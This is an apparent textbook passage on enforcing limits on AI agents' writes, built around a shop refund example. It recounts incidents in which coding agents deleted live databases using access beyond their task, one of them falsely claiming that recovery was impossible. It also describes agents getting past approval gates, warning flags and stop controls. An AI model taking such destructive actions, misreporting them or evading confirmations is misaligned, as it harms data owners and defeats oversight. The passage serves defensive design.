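The first premise is a classic principle of computer security, which Saltzer and Schroeder named complete mediation in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). They required that "every access to every object must be checked for authority", during start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as normal operation. They also warned against relying on an old check after permissions have changed.

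The shop's refund tool may check R1 perfectly, but the order table can also change through a clerk's screen, a developer's database console or a script that restores a backup. Complete mediation requires a check on all these paths.

In 1987, Clark and Wilson included this requirement in a model of data integrity, which is based on how businesses prevent fraud and error. The model has four main parts.

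| Part | Meaning | Example in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained data item | Data whose integrity the system protects | The order table |
| Unconstrained data item | Other data, such as users' input | A customer's message or the model's tool call |
| Transformation procedure | A program that people have certified to keep valid data valid | The refund procedure |
| Integrity verification procedure | A check that the protected data is valid now | A nightly job that adds up each order's refunds |

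The system must let only certified procedures change the protected data, and let each user run only the procedures authorised for that user. If a procedure takes unconstrained data as input, it must make either a valid change or no change for every possible input. To certify the refund procedure, somebody would therefore have to show that no tool call can make it break R1.

The guarantee depends on the same induction as the definition of an invariant. A single write by another program breaks the induction, because nobody has shown that that program keeps the data valid. Atomix has the same limit, since its guarantees cover only calls that go through its adapters.

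Clark and Wilson barred the people who certify a procedure from running it. For the same reason, the agent must not be able to change the guard's settings.

### Three deleted databases

In three widely reported incidents, an agent deleted a live database through a path that the existing safeguards did not cover. Most of the details come from the databases' owners and the companies whose products were involved.

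#### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with a coding agent from Replit when the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies. According to SaaStr, the app used one database for both development and live data, and the agent had direct access to it.

The main safeguard was a "code freeze", during which nobody was supposed to change anything, but it existed only as an instruction to the agent. SaaStr reported eleven warnings in capital letters and said that Replit offered no way to enforce a freeze.

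The agent also told Lemkin that recovery was impossible. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually, while his own post, which LatestLY reproduces, says that Replit's rollback function worked.

Replit then separated the development database from the live one. According to its current documentation, the agent cannot modify the live database. The agent's changes to the structure of the development database still reach the live database when the owner publishes the app, but only after the owner approves them.

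#### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes reservation and payment software for car rental companies. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, its founder, Crane, describes how the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, hit a credential problem while working in a test environment on 24 April. The agent decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token in an unrelated file and sent a single request to Railway, the company that hosted the data. Nine seconds later, the live database and the backups on the same volume were gone.

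PocketOS had created the token to manage domain names, but it gave access to everything in the account. Crane writes that Railway's tokens could not be restricted. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed but concedes that the page for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious.

Railway already had a suitable guard in its dashboard, which delayed deletions by 48 hours so that users could undo them. But the agent used an older API that deleted data immediately.

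Crane first restored a three-month-old backup, and Railway later recovered all the data. Crane's post predates that recovery, so its statement that three months of reservations were gone is out of date. Mallett (2026) repeats the statement in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* but also reports the recovery. Mallett also wrongly says that Anthropic operates Cursor. Anysphere owned Cursor, and Anthropic supplied the model.

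#### A personal website, July 2026

A developer gave Claude Opus 5 unrestricted access to a personal website's live database and let it repair the database's structure. The agent used Prisma, a tool for managing structural changes to databases. To plan a change, older versions of Prisma wipe a disposable "shadow" database without a confirmation prompt, then replay all earlier changes in it. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) reports that the agent gave Prisma the live database's address for the shadow database, and Prisma dropped all 22 tables.

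Prisma had already added a guard that detects common coding agents and asks for explicit confirmation before resetting a database (*ORM 6.15.0, AI Safety Guardrails for Destructive Commands & More*). Eleven days before the incident, Prisma (2026) announced the same check for a second command. But the agent ran a third command, which compares two versions of a database's structure and had no such check.

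Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that backups restored only part of the data. The developer eventually recovered or rebuilt most of the content. One report listed by the AI Incident Database dates the deletion to early August, but Antipov had already covered it on 30 July.

#### Closing the path

Replit and Railway closed the path that bypassed the guard instead of adding another warning. Replit removed the agent's write access to live data. Railway moved the 48-hour deletion delay into its API, so it applies to requests from people, scripts and agents. Prisma 8 no longer uses a shadow database, so nobody can enter the wrong address for one.

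A guard at the point where all paths meet is safer than a guard on each path, because nobody has to find every path first. In the shop, a database constraint for R1 applies to writes from clerks and scripts as well as the assistant. It doesn't cover refunds made on the payment provider's website. To stop the assistant from making such refunds, the shop should keep the provider's password in the refund service, where the assistant can't read it. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, makes the same point in discussing Prisma, saying that no tool can stop a program that holds the database credentials from opening its own connection.

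Some organisations still give agents such access. In October, Landymore (2026) reported in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* that an agent had deleted the final cut of a Swedish reality show. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* adds that the agent had access to the production server.

### Do stop controls stop every effect?

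Agent frameworks, the software libraries developers use to build agents, usually offer ways to pause a run for approval, cancel it or end it after a time limit. An effect can bypass these controls even when nobody has left a password exposed.

Suppose that on day 45 the assistant makes two calls at once. One pays a €20 refund on order 812, which needs a manager's approval, and the other marks the order as refunded. The framework holds the payment but lets the order be marked as refunded. If the manager then rejects the refund, the order row is wrong because it records a refund that was never paid.

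Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six frameworks with small programs that contained no model, so the results depended only on the frameworks.

| Control | What an operator would expect | What Khan found |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | The run has no effects while it waits. | In all five frameworks that can pause before an action, a parallel call took effect during the pause. |
| Resuming after approval | Completed work does not happen again. | The Python and JavaScript versions of LangGraph repeated an earlier effect. Three other frameworks did not. |
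| Cancellation | Nothing happens after the cancellation. | In all six frameworks, at least one type of running tool still took effect. |
| Time limit | Nothing happens after the deadline. | Three frameworks allowed late effects, and a fourth reported the timeout only after the effect had happened. |

In CrewAI, the sixth framework, a person reviews a tool call only after the tool has run. Khan also generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows. All 577 effects scheduled in the same step as the approval pause happened during the pause, but none of the 363 effects that came after the approval step did, because they depended on the approval.

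How often this causes harm depends on how often the model makes both calls at once. On ten tasks designed to allow it, GPT-4o made both calls at once in 14% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4%. When Khan connected live models to unmodified frameworks, 215 of 1,200 runs had an effect during the pause. In τ-bench's more natural conversations, models made their writes one at a time and the problem did not appear, but an injected instruction could reliably cause it.

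Khan's remedy, SoundGate, holds effects in a separate program outside the framework until a person approves or rejects them. It blocked every violation Khan measured and added about a millisecond per write. SoundGate assumes complete mediation, meaning that every effect passes through the gate. The operating system can force network traffic through the gate, but a tool that changes a shared file directly needs other restrictions.

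### Refusing decisions that cannot be logged

The guard can't detect writes that bypass it, but the shop can look for them by comparing the provider's list of payments with the guard's log of decisions. If the log is complete, a payment without a logged approval must have bypassed the guard.

In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw (2026) measured the overhead of keeping a complete decision log. The system saves each decision to the log before it returns an answer, and refuses the request if it can't save the decision. Each log entry also contains a cryptographic fingerprint of the previous one. These fingerprints reveal changes to old entries but not the loss of the newest ones, because the shorter log is still consistent.

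Shaw ran the system 65 times with faults, such as a crashed database or full storage, and five times without. The log contained all 125,112 decisions that clients received. For comparison, Shaw let the database confirm entries before they were safely on disk. Crashes then lost seven decisions in five runs, and every shortened log still passed its consistency check.

Keeping a complete log means that the system cannot make decisions while the log is unavailable. When each exchange with the database took an extra tenth of a second, only 12% of the requests from strictly controlled agents received an answer. Logging also took about 45% of the server's time per decision at low load. One customer organisation could make about 58 decisions per second, with 99% of the answers arriving within half a second. These figures come from a single laptop, but that rate would be ample for a shop's refunds.

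The log records decisions rather than payments, and in 287 cases the system logged a decision that the client never received. A logged decision without a payment may therefore be harmless, but the shop should investigate any payment without a logged decision. The shop also has to choose the strict setting, because by default the product lets a call run if no decision arrives and notes this in a local file.

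### A refund that satisfies every rule

Suppose every write does pass through the guard. On day 10, the owner of order 812 reports that a lamp arrived broken. The lamp cost €30, but the assistant misreads the message as a complaint about the whole order and refunds €70.

| Rule | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | 50 + 70 = 120 ≤ 120 | Satisfied |
| R2 | Order 812 exists. | Satisfied |
| R3 | Day 10 is within the 30-day limit. | Satisfied |
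| R4 | The request has one refund. | Satisfied |
| R5 | The owner asked for a refund. | Satisfied |

The shop has refunded €40 too much. Its rules allow any of the 7,000 amounts from €0.01 to €70.00, and only one is right. Better enforcement would not help, because the refund breaks no rule. Some of the harmful recoveries in AppWorld were also wrong first-time writes, which a check for duplicates would not catch.

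The shop could add a sixth rule, that a refund for a damaged item must equal the item's price. This stops the €70 refund. But if the customer bought the lamp with a 20% voucher, the right refund is €24, and a gate that uses the €30 list price blocks it. Changing the rule to "the price the customer paid" fixes this, but the rule still misses the error if the order also contains a €45 lamp and the assistant refunds that one by mistake.

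Let W be the set of writes the shop wants and A the set its rules allow. The guard makes two kinds of mistake:

- It allows the unwanted writes in A \ W, such as the €70 refund.
- It blocks the wanted writes in W \ A, such as the €24 refund.

A new rule can only make A smaller, so it may reduce the first kind of mistake but may also increase the second. The guard can't calculate either set of mistakes because it has no complete description of W.

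### Where the rules come from

People tend to write rules against dangers they already know. In the PocketOS case, the agent quoted a rule against destructive "git commands", which change the history of a project's code. The agent had deleted a storage volume, which isn't a git command, though Crane treats the deletion as a violation of that rule. Similarly, Prisma's checks for agents covered two destructive commands but missed a third.

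Saltzer and Schroeder recommended listing what is allowed instead of what is forbidden, because users will soon complain if a legitimate action is missing from the allowed list, while a dangerous action missing from a forbidden list may go unnoticed until it has done damage. Prisma 8 applies a similar idea to changes in a database's structure. It labels each operation by its effect, such as adding something or destroying data, so a reviewer doesn't need to know which commands are dangerous. Madden describes this design but gives no measurements of how well it works.

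The necessary knowledge may also be spread across several organisations. PocketOS knew what it needed the token for, and Railway knew what the token could do. Crane writes that PocketOS would never have stored the token if it had known what the token could do.

#### Rules drafted by models

A model can draft usable rules from a written policy, as in Kamath and colleagues' experiment, but somebody has to check them. Ordinary code can find some of the defects, as it did for Yu and colleagues, but it can't detect a missing rule if the policy never mentioned the subject. If the shop's policy doesn't mention vouchers, a model might guess how to treat them, but the shop has to decide what the rule is.

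#### Rules that go out of date

A correct rule can become wrong when the business changes. In the July 2026 incident, Prisma wiped the live database, then began rebuilding its structure from the project's migration files. Those files were old and did not include two of the tables, so those tables disappeared completely.

If the shop extends its refund period from 30 to 60 days, an outdated gate for R3 sends legitimate refunds to a manager, who will probably notice. If the shop shortens the period to 14 days, the old gate silently allows refunds that now need approval.

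Prisma 8 uses version numbers to detect such mismatches. The database stores the version of its current structure, and each planned change specifies the version it starts from. If the two differ, Prisma makes no change. The shop could likewise number its refund policies and have the gate hold refunds whenever the gate's policy number differs from the current one. This would detect an outdated copy of the policy, but not a policy that the shop forgot to revise.

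### Human approval

When the rules give no clear answer, the usual fallback is to ask a person. This works only if the agent cannot answer in the person's place. Madden points out that when a warning blocks an automated command, the error message often names the option that turns the warning off. An agent trying to finish its task may add that option. Crane therefore wants confirmations that an agent cannot complete, for example by text message or email to the owner.

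The person also has to know what the approval will do. Older versions of Prisma had an option that accepted any data loss a command might cause. Prisma 8 lists the tables and columns it would delete, and an approval covers only those. On Replit, an owner who publishes a renamed column has to confirm that it is a rename, or its data is lost. For order 812, the person would easily see the mistake in "€70 for one broken lamp, price €30" but not in "Approve refund on order 812?"

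People make mistakes even with good information. Khan notes the risk of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions, and excludes the quality of human decisions from SoundGate's guarantee. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick showed this tendency in a simulated flight task in 1999. People with a computer aid missed events when the aid didn't point them out, and followed its wrong advice even when reliable instruments contradicted it.

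Suppose the assistant makes 1,000 refunds a month and ten are for the wrong amount. A clerk reviews all of them and misses 30% of the wrong ones, so three get through. If a second clerk also reviewed every refund and independently missed 30% of the wrong ones, about one would get through (10 × 0.3² = 0.9). But the second clerk may check less carefully after seeing the first one's approval.

The shop could instead show a single clerk only the 100 refunds that differ most from the price of the reported item. Suppose these include eight of the ten wrong refunds, and the clerk overlooks only 10% of those eight because there is more time for each refund. Then 2 + 0.8 = 2.8 wrong refunds get through on average, slightly fewer than when one clerk reviewed all 1,000.
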